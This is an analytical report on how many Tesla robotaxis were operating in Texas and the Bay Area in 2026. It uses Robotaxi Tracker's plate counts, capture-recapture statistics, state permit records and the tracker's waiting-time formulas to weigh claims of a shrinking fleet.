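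Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi’s ‘convenience issues’ are hiding the real safety bottleneck*, published on 12 May, argued that Musk's two main reasons were really one, because long waits, small service areas and routes that avoid motorways all result from a system that isn't safe enough to expand. Musk's statement that the cars get stuck because Tesla programmed them for maximum safety partly supports this. Electrek also argued that Tesla was deliberately keeping the fleet small because more cars would drive more miles and have more crashes, but this is an inference, since Musk didn't say it.

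Electrek's main evidence was a rate of about one crash per 57,000 miles in Austin, compared with one per 229,000 miles for the average driver, according to Tesla's data. On 26 May Lambert described this as the crash rate of unsupervised vehicles, which is probably wrong. According to EVXL, the calculation used roughly 800,000 miles. Tesla had reported 650,000 paid miles by 28 January, less than a week after the first unsupervised rides, so most of the miles were driven with a monitor on board. 刘 reported that all 17 known crashes of the Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026 involved cars with a monitor.

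The crash rate could still have made Tesla cautious about removing monitors quickly, because monitors should prevent some crashes and the record was poor even with them. But that rate doesn't measure how safely the unsupervised cars drove, and Elluswamy told investors that the unsupervised service had had no incidents.

Tesla gave no reason for the lower counts of late May. Lambert thought the company was pulling cars back for safety reasons, and Carscoops also thought safety was the likely cause. BASENOR suggested a software problem, a regulatory pause or a move of vehicles elsewhere, but gave no evidence.

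The decline in Texas was among supervised cars, so Tesla may simply have been converting some of them to unsupervised service and retiring others as it needed fewer monitors. Tesla hasn't confirmed this, and it wouldn't explain the larger decline in the Bay Area, where every car still needed a driver.

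## How many cars could the count have missed?

Robotaxi Tracker could have missed about 14 unsupervised cars that were still in service in a single week of late May 2026. That estimate comes from a simple calculation using its two active counts, 20 cars in seven days and 33 in thirty. It assumes that Tesla kept the fleet steady all month, and the two counts alone can't show whether it did.

A count of different cars is a lower limit because it includes only cars with verified plates and may miss others. Duplicate entries and other errors that inflate the count probably have a smaller effect, because administrators check for them.

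The limit applies to the whole thirty-day count, so 33 is the number of cars Tesla used at some point in that period. It may have had fewer in service at the end.

### A simple model of missed cars

Suppose Tesla has N unsupervised cars in service and the tracker records each car an average of r times a week, which we call the reporting rate. Suppose also that reports arrive at random, so every car is equally likely to be reported next.

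If a car gets an average of r reports a week and the week is divided into m short intervals, the chance of a report in any one interval is r/m. The chance of no reports all week is then (1 − r/m)^m, which approaches e^(−r) as the intervals get shorter, where e is about 2.718. At an average of one report per car per week, the tracker would still miss 37% of the cars in a typical week, because some cars would get two or three reports and others would get none.

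The expected number of cars recorded in a week is therefore

N(1 − e^(−r)),

and in thirty days, which is 30/7 weeks, it is

N(1 − e^(−30r/7)).

Setting these equal to 20 and 33 gives two equations with two unknowns. Dividing the first by the second removes N and leaves a ratio of 20/33, or about 0.61. A reporting rate of 0.9 fits, since the tracker would then record 59% of the cars in a week and 98% in thirty days. N is then 20/0.59, or about 34.

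So a steady fleet of 34 cars could produce a weekly count of only 20. The count would also vary by chance, staying between 17 and 23 in roughly three weeks out of four. That variation is enough to explain the small rise since late April.

The same rate gives plausible numbers for each city. Dividing the 7-day counts of 14, 3 and 3 by 0.59 gives about 24 cars in Austin and five each in Dallas and Houston. By 13 May CleanTechnica had found 27, 5 and 6 cars on the site's list for those cities, so if these estimates are right, nearly every unsupervised car ever verified was still in use.

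About six of the 39 cars on that list had no report in the thirty days to late May. At 0.9 reports a week, a working car has only a 2% chance of going unreported for that long, so most of the six had probably stopped giving rides around the end of April.

An older estimate gives a rough check on the reporting rate. In March 2026, a contributor to the Motley Fool forum thread *Tracking Tesla's Progress on Autonomy and Robotics* (2026) calculated from approximate daily sightings that it took about 28 days to be 95% confident of having seen every active car. If the 95% applies to each car separately, the rate was about 0.75 reports per car per week. If it applies together to all 45 cars active at the time, the rate was about 1.7.

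### Did cars go unseen, or did Tesla withdraw them?

Electrek interpreted the low 7-day count as a sign that Tesla was pulling cars back. If so, the tracker recorded 33 cars over the month because Tesla had about that many at the start, and 20 in the last week because few others were still in service.

The two counts can't rule this out, because allowing for withdrawals adds a third unknown. Every combination in the table produces counts of 20 cars in seven days and 33 in thirty, provided the tracker recorded each withdrawn car at least once before it left.

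| Reports per car per week | Share of cars recorded in a week | Cars still in service in late May | Cars withdrawn during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 34 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 70% | 29 | about 5 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 26 | about 7 |
| 2 | 86% | 23 | about 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | about 12 |

Rates well below 0.9 reports per car per week don't fit the tracker's counts unless many cars joined late in the month. At 0.5, Tesla would have needed 51 cars for the tracker to record 20 in a week, and the tracker should then have recorded about 45 in thirty days.

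More detailed data could separate these cases through capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* (McIntyre, Fellows and colleagues, 2022) describes using the method to estimate the size of groups that are hard to count, such as people who inject drugs.

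Cars are already marked by their number plates. Suppose the tracker recorded 20 cars in the last week of May and 20 in the first week of June, and 12 cars appeared in both weeks. Finding 12 of the first 20 cars again suggests that the tracker records about 60% of the fleet each week, so the fleet has about 33 cars. If 19 cars appeared in both weeks, the estimate would be 21.

Even one week's data would help if it included the number of reports for each car. Böhning and van der Heijden (2009), in *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches*, explain how to estimate a population from a single list on which the same individual can appear repeatedly. One of the formulas they discuss, by the statistician Anne Chao, needs only the number of individuals on the list (n), the number recorded exactly once (f₁) and the number recorded exactly twice (f₂):

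estimated population = n + f₁²/(2f₂).

With a steady fleet of 34, about 12 of the 20 cars would have one report and about six would have two. Chao's formula then gives 20 + 144/12 = 32. If only 21 cars were left and each got three reports a week, about three cars would have one report and five would have two. The formula then gives 21.

McKanna could also check whether the 13 cars that the tracker recorded earlier in the month, but not in the last week, were seen again over the next seven days. At a reporting rate of 0.9, about eight should have reappeared if all 13 were still in service, and none if Tesla had withdrawn them. No outlet seems to have published this comparison.

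Later counts suggest that Tesla did withdraw some cars. Sherwood News' *The number of Tesla Robotaxis on the road has been going down*, apparently from June, reported that the tracker's count of active unsupervised cars in Texas had dropped from a peak of around 40 to about 30 in a month. These were presumably 30-day counts, since the article reported that counts for the last week alone were even lower. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because a 30-day count would barely change if the fleet and the reporting rate were steady.

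But the reporting rate could have fallen too. Electrek reported a 7-day count of 14 unsupervised cars in June. If that figure and Sherwood's 30 describe roughly the same time, the model gives a fleet of about 33 cars and a reporting rate of 0.55. So the fleet may have stayed the same size as in late May while contributors reported each car less often.

Sherwood also had evidence from outside the tracker. Ashwini Anburajan, chief executive of the ride-price comparison app Obi, said that Tesla was "appearing in far fewer searches". This supports the idea that Tesla's service really declined, but she didn't separate unsupervised cars from the supervised ones in the Bay Area, which had declined much more.

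### What happens when the assumptions are wrong?

**Some cars get more reports than others.** This makes the estimate too low, because rarely reported cars are the most likely to be missing from both counts. Böhning and van der Heijden show how large the error can be, using a list of 3,346 methamphetamine users who had contacted treatment institutions in Bangkok. Assuming everyone was equally likely to make contact gave an estimate of about 15,000 users. A method less sensitive to that assumption gave about 34,000.

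The Tesla counts also fit a larger fleet in which some cars are reported much more often than others. Suppose 18 busy cars each got two reports a week, while 31 others each got about one report every six and a half weeks. The tracker would again record about 20 cars in seven days and 33 in thirty, but the fleet would have 49 cars instead of 34. Statistics alone can't solve this problem. *Estimation of capture probabilities using generalized estimating equations and mixed effects approaches* cites a proof that, when individuals differ in how easily they are caught, the data can't determine the population size without strong assumptions about those differences.

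**A few people in a few districts log most of the rides.** This also tends to make the estimate too low. If the same people ride in the same districts every week, they keep recording the same cars and rarely see the cars that operate elsewhere. McIntyre and colleagues describe the same effect in capture-recapture, where a positive link between two samples leads to an underestimate.

When one passenger repeatedly gets the same car within a few days, the extra rides make that car look easier to find than it is. This affects Chao's formula but is less of a problem for the model, which uses only whether a car appeared at all.

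**Cars join during the month.** The tracker has less time to record these cars, so the estimate is slightly too low. The unsupervised list grew by 13 cars between 30 April and 7 May, but people still had about three weeks to report those cars. At a rate of 0.9, this lowers the estimate by less than one car.

**Cars leave during the month.** This makes the estimate too high for the end of the month, as the table shows. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a count across seven Cambodian cities, similarly warns that children entering or leaving the area during its two-day data collection would have inflated the result.

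**Tesla rotates cars between the road and the depot.** If each car rests on random days, the reporting rate falls but the fleet estimate remains reasonable. Long rests are more of a problem. *Estimating temporary emigration from capture-recapture data in the presence of latent identification* (2025) notes that common methods give biased results when an individual's absence depends on whether it was absent before. If cars rest for weeks at a time, the model's estimate of 34 would be closer to the number used during the month than to the number working in any one week.

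**Reports arrive late.** A backlog of unapproved reports would make the 7-day count too low but would barely change the fleet estimate. If the true 7-day count was 23, the model's estimate would be 33 cars instead of 34.

### Could 50 unsupervised cars have gone unnoticed in Austin?

A post in the forum thread *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026* argues that Tesla could not have had 50 unsupervised cars regularly carrying passengers in Austin. The tracker had logged 342 unsupervised rides in 90 days but had only ever recorded about 28 unsupervised plates in Austin. With 50 cars, each plate should have come up about seven times on average, so the tracker should have found nearly all of them.

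The post is undated, but its contents place it in the summer of 2026. It appears to settle a prediction from another thread, *Predictions in mobility technology*, that Tesla would not have 50 such cars in Austin by 21 June 2026. It also contains the phrase "after one year of very intense effort" and mentions the upcoming earnings call, normally held in late July. The plate count is also consistent with this date, since CleanTechnica had found 27 in mid-May. The 90 days therefore began between late March and late April and include all of May.

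The arithmetic is correct. Spreading 342 rides over 50 cars gives an average of 6.84 rides each, so the chance that a particular car gets none is e^(−6.84), or about 0.1%. If there were 50 cars, the tracker would have had to miss 22 of them, and the chance of missing even one is only about 5%.

The argument assumes that all 50 cars were in service for most of the 90 days. If Tesla had added 22 cars in the last week, the count could easily have missed more than half of them. The argument therefore rules out a steady fleet of 50 but not an expansion just before the post.

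It also assumes that each ride is an independent draw from the whole fleet. Ethan McKanna repeatedly got the same car, so this isn't quite true, but the error would have to be very large for the count to have missed many cars. For a fleet of 50 to show only 28 plates, the 342 rides would have to be equivalent to about 41 independent ones, as if passengers always took eight rides in a row in the same car.

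The other 22 cars may have worked where contributors never went, but they would then have to be almost entirely separate from the service contributors used. If those cars had provided even 1% of contributors' rides, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of them would appear among the 342.

The slow growth in plates also suggests that the count missed few cars. If Tesla had the uneven fleet of 49 described above, the site would have verified 39 cars by mid-May and should have found about five more in the next thirty days. In Austin, where most of the cars were, the list grew only from 27 to about 28 by the time of the post. Outdated "supervised" labels weaken this evidence, and The Next Web reported in August that better data explained part of a later jump in the unsupervised count.

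The author concludes only that Tesla does not have 50 vehicles that provide unsupervised rides most of the day, cover a meaningful part of Austin and drive substantial distances. Tesla could own other robotaxis that do not meet these conditions. The fine print in the *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026* thread requires a taxi to operate at least 18 hours a day and average at least 30 miles, so cars that sat in a depot would not count.

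The 342 rides, about 27 a week, are also evidence of how many cars Tesla had withdrawn by late May. If the rides cover all three Texas cities and only 20 cars were in service, 27 random rides would be in about 15 different cars. With 34 cars in service, they would be in 18 or 19, close to the 20 that the tracker recorded. If the rides were all in Austin, the city would have needed about 18 cars in service for the tracker to record 14.

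Either way, the tracker probably missed several working cars in the last week of May. The bottom row of the table would require more than 60 reports a week, over twice the number of logged rides. This is only moderate evidence, because photographs could make up some of the difference and contributors may have been unusually active that week.

Ride and car totals from the same short period would give a firmer answer. Engadget published both in August, when the tracker had recorded 170 rides on 54 cars in Austin over two weeks. The model estimates a fleet of about 57 from those figures, so the tracker would have missed only about three cars.

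### The claim that the tracker misses hundreds of cars

Commenting on the Manifold prediction market *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* in early 2026, Brian Wang argued that the tracker was missing most of Tesla's fleet. He estimated that Tesla had more than 1,000 active robotaxis, about 800 in the Bay Area and 200 in Austin, and more than 2,000 including cars set aside for the service.

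Wang's best evidence was a comparison with Waymo. The tracker had found 139 of the roughly 200 Waymos in Austin, so it was missing about 30%. In the Bay Area it had found only 67 out of 1,000. Wang argued that Teslas should be even harder to find because they look like ordinary cars, without Waymo's conspicuous sensors.

That is a fair point about passers-by, but many reports come from passengers, who know which car they are in. Robotaxi Tracker also warns that its crowd-sourced Waymo data are incomplete and that coverage varies greatly by area. The site's contributors were mostly following Tesla, so the share of Waymos they logged is a poor guide to the share of Teslas they logged. Applying the Austin ratio to the 28 unsupervised plates would still give only 40 cars, and nearly all of those should have turned up in 342 rides too.

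Wang thought the main cause of the undercount was that fewer than 1% of customers submitted a plate. But a small share of passengers can report most of the cars in a fleet. If each car gives 100 rides a week and passengers log 1% of them, the tracker gets an average of one report per car per week. It would record 63% of the cars in a week and 99% in thirty days. For the tracker to miss most cars over a month, passengers would have to log far less than 1% of rides, or the cars would have to give very few rides.

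He also cited Musk's January figure of "well over 500" cars. Trackers showed about 200 at the time, according to Electrek. If Musk meant cars then in service, the tracker was indeed missing more than half, and most of the missing cars would have been supervised. But elsewhere in the thread Wang said contributors had collected more than 400 plates in total. If Musk's figure was also cumulative, the tracker had found up to four-fifths of the cars.

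Wang based his estimate of the cars standing ready on a California filing from December 2025 that, by his account, listed 1,655 vehicles and 798 drivers. Every car in the Bay Area service needs a driver, so Tesla could have operated at most 798 at once, and fewer if the drivers worked in shifts. The filing may show what Tesla was preparing for, but not that the cars were carrying passengers. Wang also estimated that more than 200 cars were used only for employees' rides, but he gave no source.

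A commenter on Manifold doubted that the tracker undercounts cars, because it adjusts its plots to match Tesla's official figures. The tracker does this with its mileage estimates but not with its car counts, so the objection doesn't answer Wang.

The official Texas figure is a stronger objection. Tesla had 42 registered vehicles in the whole state on 28 May, Bloomberg reported, while Wang had estimated 200 in Austin alone a few months earlier. His claim could still be partly right about the Bay Area, but it gives no reason to think that the May counts missed hundreds of unsupervised cars. California had none, and Wang mentioned only eight or more cars in Austin without a monitor.

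### Do parked cars belong in the count?

No statistical correction can account for cars that never go out. Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2024, *singleRcapture*) point out that estimates from a single list cover only the observable part of a population, because the list contains no information about members that could not appear in it. The model's 34 cars therefore include those that were working but unreported, and exclude any that stayed in a depot all month.

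Whether to include parked cars depends on what the number is for. Someone trying to get a ride cares only about the cars on the road. An investor may also want to know how many cars Tesla could put into service at short notice, which would include any parked car that is charged, maintained and approved for unsupervised driving. Registration doesn't show that a car is ready for service, and EVXL noted that the state's register and the tracker measure different things.

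The 56 inactive cars that CleanTechnica found listed in Austin are harder to classify. Some may have been idle between shifts of several weeks, and others may have left the service permanently. Adding all 56 to the fleet would count any retired cars as reserves.

The choice also affects comparisons with Waymo. A Tesla total that includes parked cars is the fairer comparison for Waymo's 3,791 recalled vehicles. The tracker's 20 or 33 unsupervised cars are more comparable to the number of Waymos that gave rides in the same week or month.

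## Did Tesla's supervised fleet in California really fall to nine cars?

The fleet probably did not fall to nine cars. Robotaxi Tracker recorded nine Bay Area cars in the seven days to 26 May 2026, but 52 over thirty days. The thirty-day count was 107 in late April, so it roughly halved. That is a large decline, but much smaller than the drop from 107 to 9 that several outlets reported.

### A charter permit and a human driver

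Tesla applied for a permit to carry passengers in California in November 2024 and received it in March 2025. BusinessGhana's *What Tesla can and can't do in California* explains that this charter-party permit is for companies that own their cars, employ the drivers and offer prearranged trips. Uber and Lyft hold a different kind of permit.

The permit covers only ordinary cars with human drivers. In July 2025, after reports that Tesla was about to launch robotaxis around San Francisco, the Public Utilities Commission said Tesla could not carry the public in an autonomous vehicle "with or without a driver" (Roy and Kirkham, 2025, *Tesla plans to expand chartered transport service, California regulator says*). A commission spokeswoman said Tesla had not applied for permission to do so (ABC7 News, *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*).

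Tesla's drivers nevertheless use its self-driving software on almost every trip. California allows this because it does not class a Level 2 system as autonomous. In comments to the commission, Tesla (2025) wrote that the driver decides when to switch the software on or off, but should drive manually if a passenger asks at the start of a ride.

None of the Bay Area cars could therefore count as unsupervised. To remove the drivers, Tesla would need further permits from both the commission and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In February 2026 it had only the DMV's entry-level permit, which allows tests with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported a month later that Tesla had not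 applied for the commission's autonomous-vehicle permit. In June, representatives of both agencies told Bloomberg that the company still hadn't taken the steps needed for a driverless service, according to Insurance Journal.

Carscoops wrote that Californian regulators "still block" Tesla from running unsupervised cars, but the regulators had no application to refuse. The rules forbid Tesla from running such cars without the permits.

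### From 107 cars to 52

The Bay Area count had probably been falling for some time before May. In February, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* reported that independent trackers listed roughly 200 Teslas, about 42 of them in Austin, which leaves around 158 for the Bay Area. Sherwood News later reported that the Bay Area alone had peaked at about 200 active cars and then dropped to about 50.

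The two outlets disagree about when the peak came. Sherwood's article, apparently from early June, placed it "a couple months ago", while Electrek's chart for the whole service peaked around December and January. The winter date fits better with Tesla North's *Tesla Adds More Robotaxis to Bay Area Ride-Hailing Fleet* (2026), which described the fleet as expanding on 10 January.

BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 400 Active Vehicles* (2026) gives a much higher number. On 10 March it relayed an X post listing 355 active cars in the Bay Area and 45 in Austin. The 355 was probably a cumulative count, because it is far above Sherwood's peak for active cars. BASENOR also said California's rules for autonomous vehicles gave Tesla a clearer path to expand there, but the Bay Area service doesn't operate under those rules.

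| Date | Bay Area cars | Type of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 158 (inferred) | Not stated | Electrek |
| 10 March | 355 | Called active, probably cumulative | BASENOR |
| Late April | 107 | 30-day active | Electrek |
| 26 May | 9 | 7-day active | Electrek |
| Late May | 52 | 30-day active | Carscoops |
| Apparently early June | about 50 | Presumably 30-day active | Sherwood News |

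Between late April and late May, the 30-day count fell by 51%.

### Where "165 to 9" comes from

On 26 May Electrek wrote that the Bay Area fleet, "which accounted for 107 of the 165 total active vehicles", had "cratered to just 9". The 165 is a thirty-day count for all of Tesla's locations, while the 9 is a seven-day count for the Bay Area alone. A hurried reader can easily take the 165 as the starting point for California and wrongly calculate a fall of 95%.

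Comparing nine with 107 keeps to the same area but still gives a fall of 92%, because the two counts cover different periods. Electrek's April article said its figures covered thirty days. Its May article left this out, and so did outlets that relied on it. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, wrote that the number of cars operating in the Bay Area "plunged to nine from 107 in April". EVXL's May article said only that the operation had shrunk to single digits.

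Carscoops repeated the drop from 107 to 9. In the next paragraph, it reported that 52 cars had been in use across the Bay Area in the past thirty days, but it didn't point out that 52 was the figure to compare with 107.

刘's claim that Tesla withdrew 158 cars from the Bay Area is harder to trace because the article gives no source for it. Subtracting 9 from 165 gives 156, not 158. Subtracting Austin's 42 cars from the 200 that Electrek reported in February does give 158. If the figure came from there, it was the size of the Bay Area fleet in winter, not the number of cars withdrawn. The match may be a coincidence, since both of Electrek's figures were rounded.

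### Could the nine be due to chance?

Suppose contributors reported each of the 52 cars exactly once, at a random time during the thirty days. The chance that a particular report fell in the last seven days is 7/30, so the expected number of cars in the 7-day count is

52 × 7/30 ≈ 12.

The actual number would vary around 12 and would be nine or lower about one time in five. On this assumption, a 7-day count of nine is not unusual even if Tesla withdrew no cars in May.

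The result depends heavily on assuming one report per car. With two reports each, about 21 of the 52 cars should have appeared in the last week, and the chance of seeing nine or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. If the Bay Area had matched the Texan rate of about 0.9 reports per car per week, about 31 should have appeared. A count of nine would then be strong evidence that Tesla had withdrawn cars or that contributors had nearly stopped reporting them.

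Reporting was probably less complete in the Bay Area than in Texas. The tracker had found only a small fraction of the Waymos around San Francisco, but most of those in Austin. People following Tesla's progress also had less reason to log a ride with a driver. But nobody has published the number of reports per car, so the count of nine isn't enough to tell whether the fleet collapsed during May.

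If chance explains the count of nine, the fleet was probably much larger than 52, because when most recorded cars have only one report, many others usually have none. A steady fleet of 150 cars that received 64 random reports in a month would produce a 30-day count of about 52. The expected 7-day count would be 14, and a count of nine or lower would occur about one time in fifteen.

Sherwood's figure is modest evidence against a collapse. If Tesla had cut the Bay Area fleet to nine cars by mid-May, the 30-day count should have been falling quickly by early June as older sightings expired, but it was still about 50. However, the article is undated, and its chart may have been only a few days newer than the one Carscoops used.

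### Fewer cars or fewer reports?

The fall from 107 to 52 is too large to be chance, but it could come from a drop in reporting. A steady fleet of 150 cars would produce a 30-day count of 107 from about 187 reports and a count of 52 from 64, so contributors would have had to send in about two-thirds fewer reports.

A few enthusiasts could make that difference, because the tracker relies on reports from a tiny share of all rides. In its October 2025 filing, Tesla said it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California since the July launch, or about 430 a day. At that pace, 64 reports would cover one ride in 200.

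The number of Bay Area rides logged on the tracker each month would help settle the matter, but the published car counts don't include it. If logged rides stayed level while the number of different cars halved, Tesla was probably using fewer cars. If both fell together, either cause could explain the decline.

A general drop in reporting is less likely because the tracker's 7-day and 30-day counts of unsupervised cars in Texas both rose slightly between late April and late May. For reduced reporting to explain the California decline, contributors around San Francisco would have had to lose interest while those in Texas did not. That is possible, since Texas had driverless rides and the Bay Area did not.

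Outside evidence also suggests there were fewer cars, though none of it is specific to California. The price-comparison app Obi found Teslas in fewer searches, but Austin was the only city its chief executive mentioned to Sherwood News. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies noted fewer robotaxis and longer waits, but they may have used the tracker. The Bloomberg reporter who described long waits and failed pick-ups had tested the service in Austin.

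State records don't show which of the two explanations is right, because they count the cars Tesla is allowed to use rather than the cars in use. Business Insider's *Tesla has registered more than 1,000 new vehicles for its 'Robotaxi' fleet* reported that Tesla had 1,655 vehicles and 798 drivers registered with the commission, up from 28 cars and 128 drivers at the launch. Waymo had 1,955 vehicles registered in the state and said that more than 1,000 were operating in the region.

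The driver total would be more informative, but Tesla doesn't have to update the state when it adds drivers, so the true number of drivers may have been above 798. The commission had considered extending its quarterly reporting to Level 2 ride-hailing services, which might have provided better data. Tesla argued that the reporting would be "burdensome", according to Electrek.

Tesla probably did reduce the Bay Area fleet in spring 2026, but the size of the cut is uncertain and the company gave no reason for it. Electrek's explanation for the shrinking fleet, that more cars would mean more crashes, fits California poorly because every car there had a driver. In the October filing, Tesla listed only three incidents it had reported to the federal road-safety regulator, and blamed none on its software. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, another vehicle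 hit the Tesla from behind.

Sherwood News suggested that Tesla might be preparing to switch to the Cybercab, but that doesn't explain the Bay Area decline either, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel and Tesla's permit there requires a human driver. Cost is a more natural guess, since Tesla had to pay a driver for every car and the rides did little to show that its cars could work without one.

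### Musk's "well over 500" cars

Most of the cars in Musk's January 2026 figure for those carrying paying customers would have to be in California. The tracker listed only about 42 in Austin, so even a total of 500 would require around 460 in the Bay Area, almost three times the 158 implied by Electrek's figures.

News reports made the claim sound firmer than it was. Fortune (2026) wrote that Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco but did not say in that passage that most had drivers. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) more carefully called them "rideshare vehicles" and compared the Bay Area service to Uber.

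According to MarketBeat, Musk also said that the size of the fleet varied with demand and the time of day. This suggests that he meant cars on the road at a given time, not every car that had ever carried a customer. But 798 drivers would have struggled to keep 460 Bay Area cars on the road at once. If each worked five days a week, about 570 would be on duty on an average day. Split into two shifts, they could drive about 285 cars at a time.

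Tesla could more easily have used 460 different cars over a day or a week. If it did, the tracker was counting only about a third of the Bay Area fleet. At the same share, the later counts would imply about 310 cars in late April and 150 in late May. If Musk's figure was cumulative after all, it is weak evidence of the fleet's size in either month. His 500 is therefore consistent with a Bay Area fleet well above 52, but undercounting could explain the decline only if the tracker's coverage also got worse.

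### The Bay Area service after May

The Bay Area service kept running after the low counts, and its cars still had drivers in August 2026, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026). The post reported that Tesla's robotaxi service had moved its closing time from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. BASENOR guessed that Tesla wanted to avoid sending supervised cars to people who expected driverless ones, but that makes little sense for the Bay Area, where every ride was supervised at every hour.

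BASENOR also wrote that California requires 50,000 miles of supervised testing before a company can apply for driverless permits. The Bay Area cars could cover that distance within weeks, but their passenger trips presumably don't count, because under Tesla's permit they are ordinary cars with human drivers.

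## What do waiting times say about the number of cars on the road?

Waiting times show roughly how many robotaxis are free to pick up a passenger at a given moment, which can be far fewer than Tesla uses in a week. A Reuters reporter's checks in Austin in April 2026 suggest that one to three cars were typically free. Nobody seems to have published similar checks for late May, when Robotaxi Tracker could no longer collect Tesla's waiting times.

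### How the tracker collects waiting times

Tesla's app shows an estimated waiting time (ETA) before a passenger confirms a ride. In December 2025 Ethan McKanna told Electrek that his server requested these estimates every five minutes for about ten points in both service areas, Austin and the Bay Area. Unlike the plate counts, this method doesn't depend on anyone reporting a car.

The tracker records a point as available if the app returns a number of minutes, and as unavailable if the app returns "high service demand" or an error. An unavailable point can therefore mean that every car is busy, that no car is on the road, or that the request failed. In February 2026 Electrek reported that Tesla's Austin service shut down when it rained, which would make every point unavailable regardless of fleet size.

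According to its methodology page of 11 April 2026, the tracker collected Tesla's waiting times only in Austin and the Bay Area. It seems to have added Dallas and Houston soon afterwards. *Tesla launches robotaxis in Dallas and Houston, and oops, it's already unavailable* (Hawkins, 2026) used the tracker to report that robotaxis were available for brief periods in the two cities on Sunday 19 April and unavailable by Monday morning.

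Hawkins also wrote that the tracker showed 46 vehicles "available" in Austin. That was almost certainly the number of known passenger cars, since Axios reported more than 40 in the city that week. The tracker also estimates how many cars are free to take a passenger, but its formula can't produce a number close to 46.

By 27 May, Robotaxi Tracker's *Live wait times* page carried a notice that Tesla tracking was down because "the provider is blocking data collection". The notice gave no start date. Because of the outage, waiting times can't be used to check the count of 20 unsupervised cars published on 26 May.

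Researchers have used ride-hailing apps to count cars before. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, studied Uber from the outside because the company published no data on supply or demand. Mislove and Wilson later counted Uber and Lyft cars in San Francisco. Their task was easier than McKanna's because those apps showed each user the eight nearest cars, as Northeastern University's *No one knew just how many Ubers and Lyfts were out there* explains. McKanna has only a waiting time for each point and has to infer how many cars could have produced it.

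### How does the tracker estimate the number of active cars?

The tracker estimates the smallest number of cars that could explain the ETAs at all its points. It first takes the median ETA for each point over the last 30 minutes, leaving out points where no car was available. It then limits extreme values, by default raising ETAs below the 20th percentile to that level and lowering ETAs above the 90th percentile to that level.

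Next, the tracker converts each ETA into a distance, using an assumed driving speed and a factor for road detours. It then draws a circle with that radius around the point and assumes there is a car somewhere inside.

The methodology page doesn't give the speed or the detour factor. The example below assumes that cars travel at 24 miles an hour and that road trips are a third longer than the straight-line distance, so each minute of waiting corresponds to 0.3 miles in a straight line. For simplicity, it also places the five points and all the cars on one line across the city.

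| Point | Position (mile) | Median ETA (minutes) | ETA after limits (minutes) | Radius (miles) | There must be a car between miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.3 and 5.7 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 5.0 and 11.0 |
| C | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 | 10.0 and 16.0 |
| D | 17 | 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 12.5 and 21.5 |
| E | 23 | 25 | 21 | 6.3 | 16.7 and 29.3 |

The tracker calculates a high and a low figure from these circles. For the high figure, it assumes that cars stand only at the points and finds the fewest cars that can serve every point. A and B each need their own car, because no other point lies within their limits. A car at C can serve both C and D, but E is too far away and needs another, so the high figure is four cars.

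The tracker's low figure is the size of the largest group of points that could not share a car. The ranges for A, C and E don't overlap, so those three points need three different cars. B overlaps with both A and C, and D overlaps with both C and E, so neither can join the group, and the low figure is three.

The tracker's middle estimate is the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product:

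√(3 × 4) ≈ 3.5 cars.

Three cars are enough here. One at mile 5.5 would serve A and B, one at mile 14 would serve C and D, and one at mile 23 would serve E. The high figure is larger only because the tracker's method doesn't allow for cars between the points.

The "Est. Active Vehicles" figure leaves out many active cars. Ten cars waiting beside point A would produce the same ETAs as one. Cars carrying passengers also have little effect on ETAs unless they are about to become free. If every car in the city were busy and the app showed "high service demand" everywhere, the tracker would have no ETAs to estimate from, even if Tesla had a record number of cars on the road.

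The number of points also caps the estimate, because the tracker counts at most one car per point. In December it checked 11 points in Austin, so it could not have shown more than 11 active cars there, however many Tesla had on the road. McKanna describes the result as the minimum number of cars needed to explain the ETAs, and warns that it is sensitive to inflated ETAs and uneven sampling.

An inflated ETA makes the estimate too low. Suppose Tesla adds five minutes to every quote in the example so that cars rarely arrive late. The circles grow, and the largest group of points that can't share a car is now A and C. Three cars at A, B and D can serve every point. The estimate falls from 3.5 to √(2 × 3), or about 2.4, although no car has moved.

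### The separate formula for idle cars

The tracker's home page had a second estimate, "Est. Available", of how many cars were idle and ready to accept a ride. It uses the shortest ETA at any point, the average ETA, and the number of points where a car is available.

The shortest ETA gives an "idle confidence" score:

idle confidence = 1 − shortest ETA/10.

McKanna's reasoning is that a wait of under two or three minutes almost always means an idle car nearby, because Tesla could hardly predict the end of another passenger's ride that precisely. The average ETA gives a score for how much spare capacity the service has:

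system slack = 1 − average ETA/12.

Neither score can fall below zero. The formula combines them and multiplies by the square root of the number of available points, since neighbouring points probably share cars:

idle cars = (0.7 × idle confidence + 0.3 × system slack) × √(available points) × 1.5.

The site's first worked scenario has 12 available points, a shortest ETA of two minutes and an average ETA of five minutes. The idle confidence is 0.8 and the system slack is about 0.58, so the combined score is about 0.73. Multiplying that score by √12 and 1.5 gives 3.8, which rounds to four cars.

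Robotaxi Tracker explains why short waits should raise the estimate, but not why the constants have these values. The 10- and 12-minute cut-offs, the 70% and 30% weights and the multiplier of 1.5 all appear to be McKanna's judgement. Checking them would require data from periods when the number of idle cars was known, and the page doesn't mention any such test. A multiplier of 1 instead of 1.5 would give three cars instead of four.

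With 11 points, the formula can't give more than √11 × 1.5, or about five cars, even if the ETA is zero everywhere. A separate rule limits the estimate to half the number of available points.

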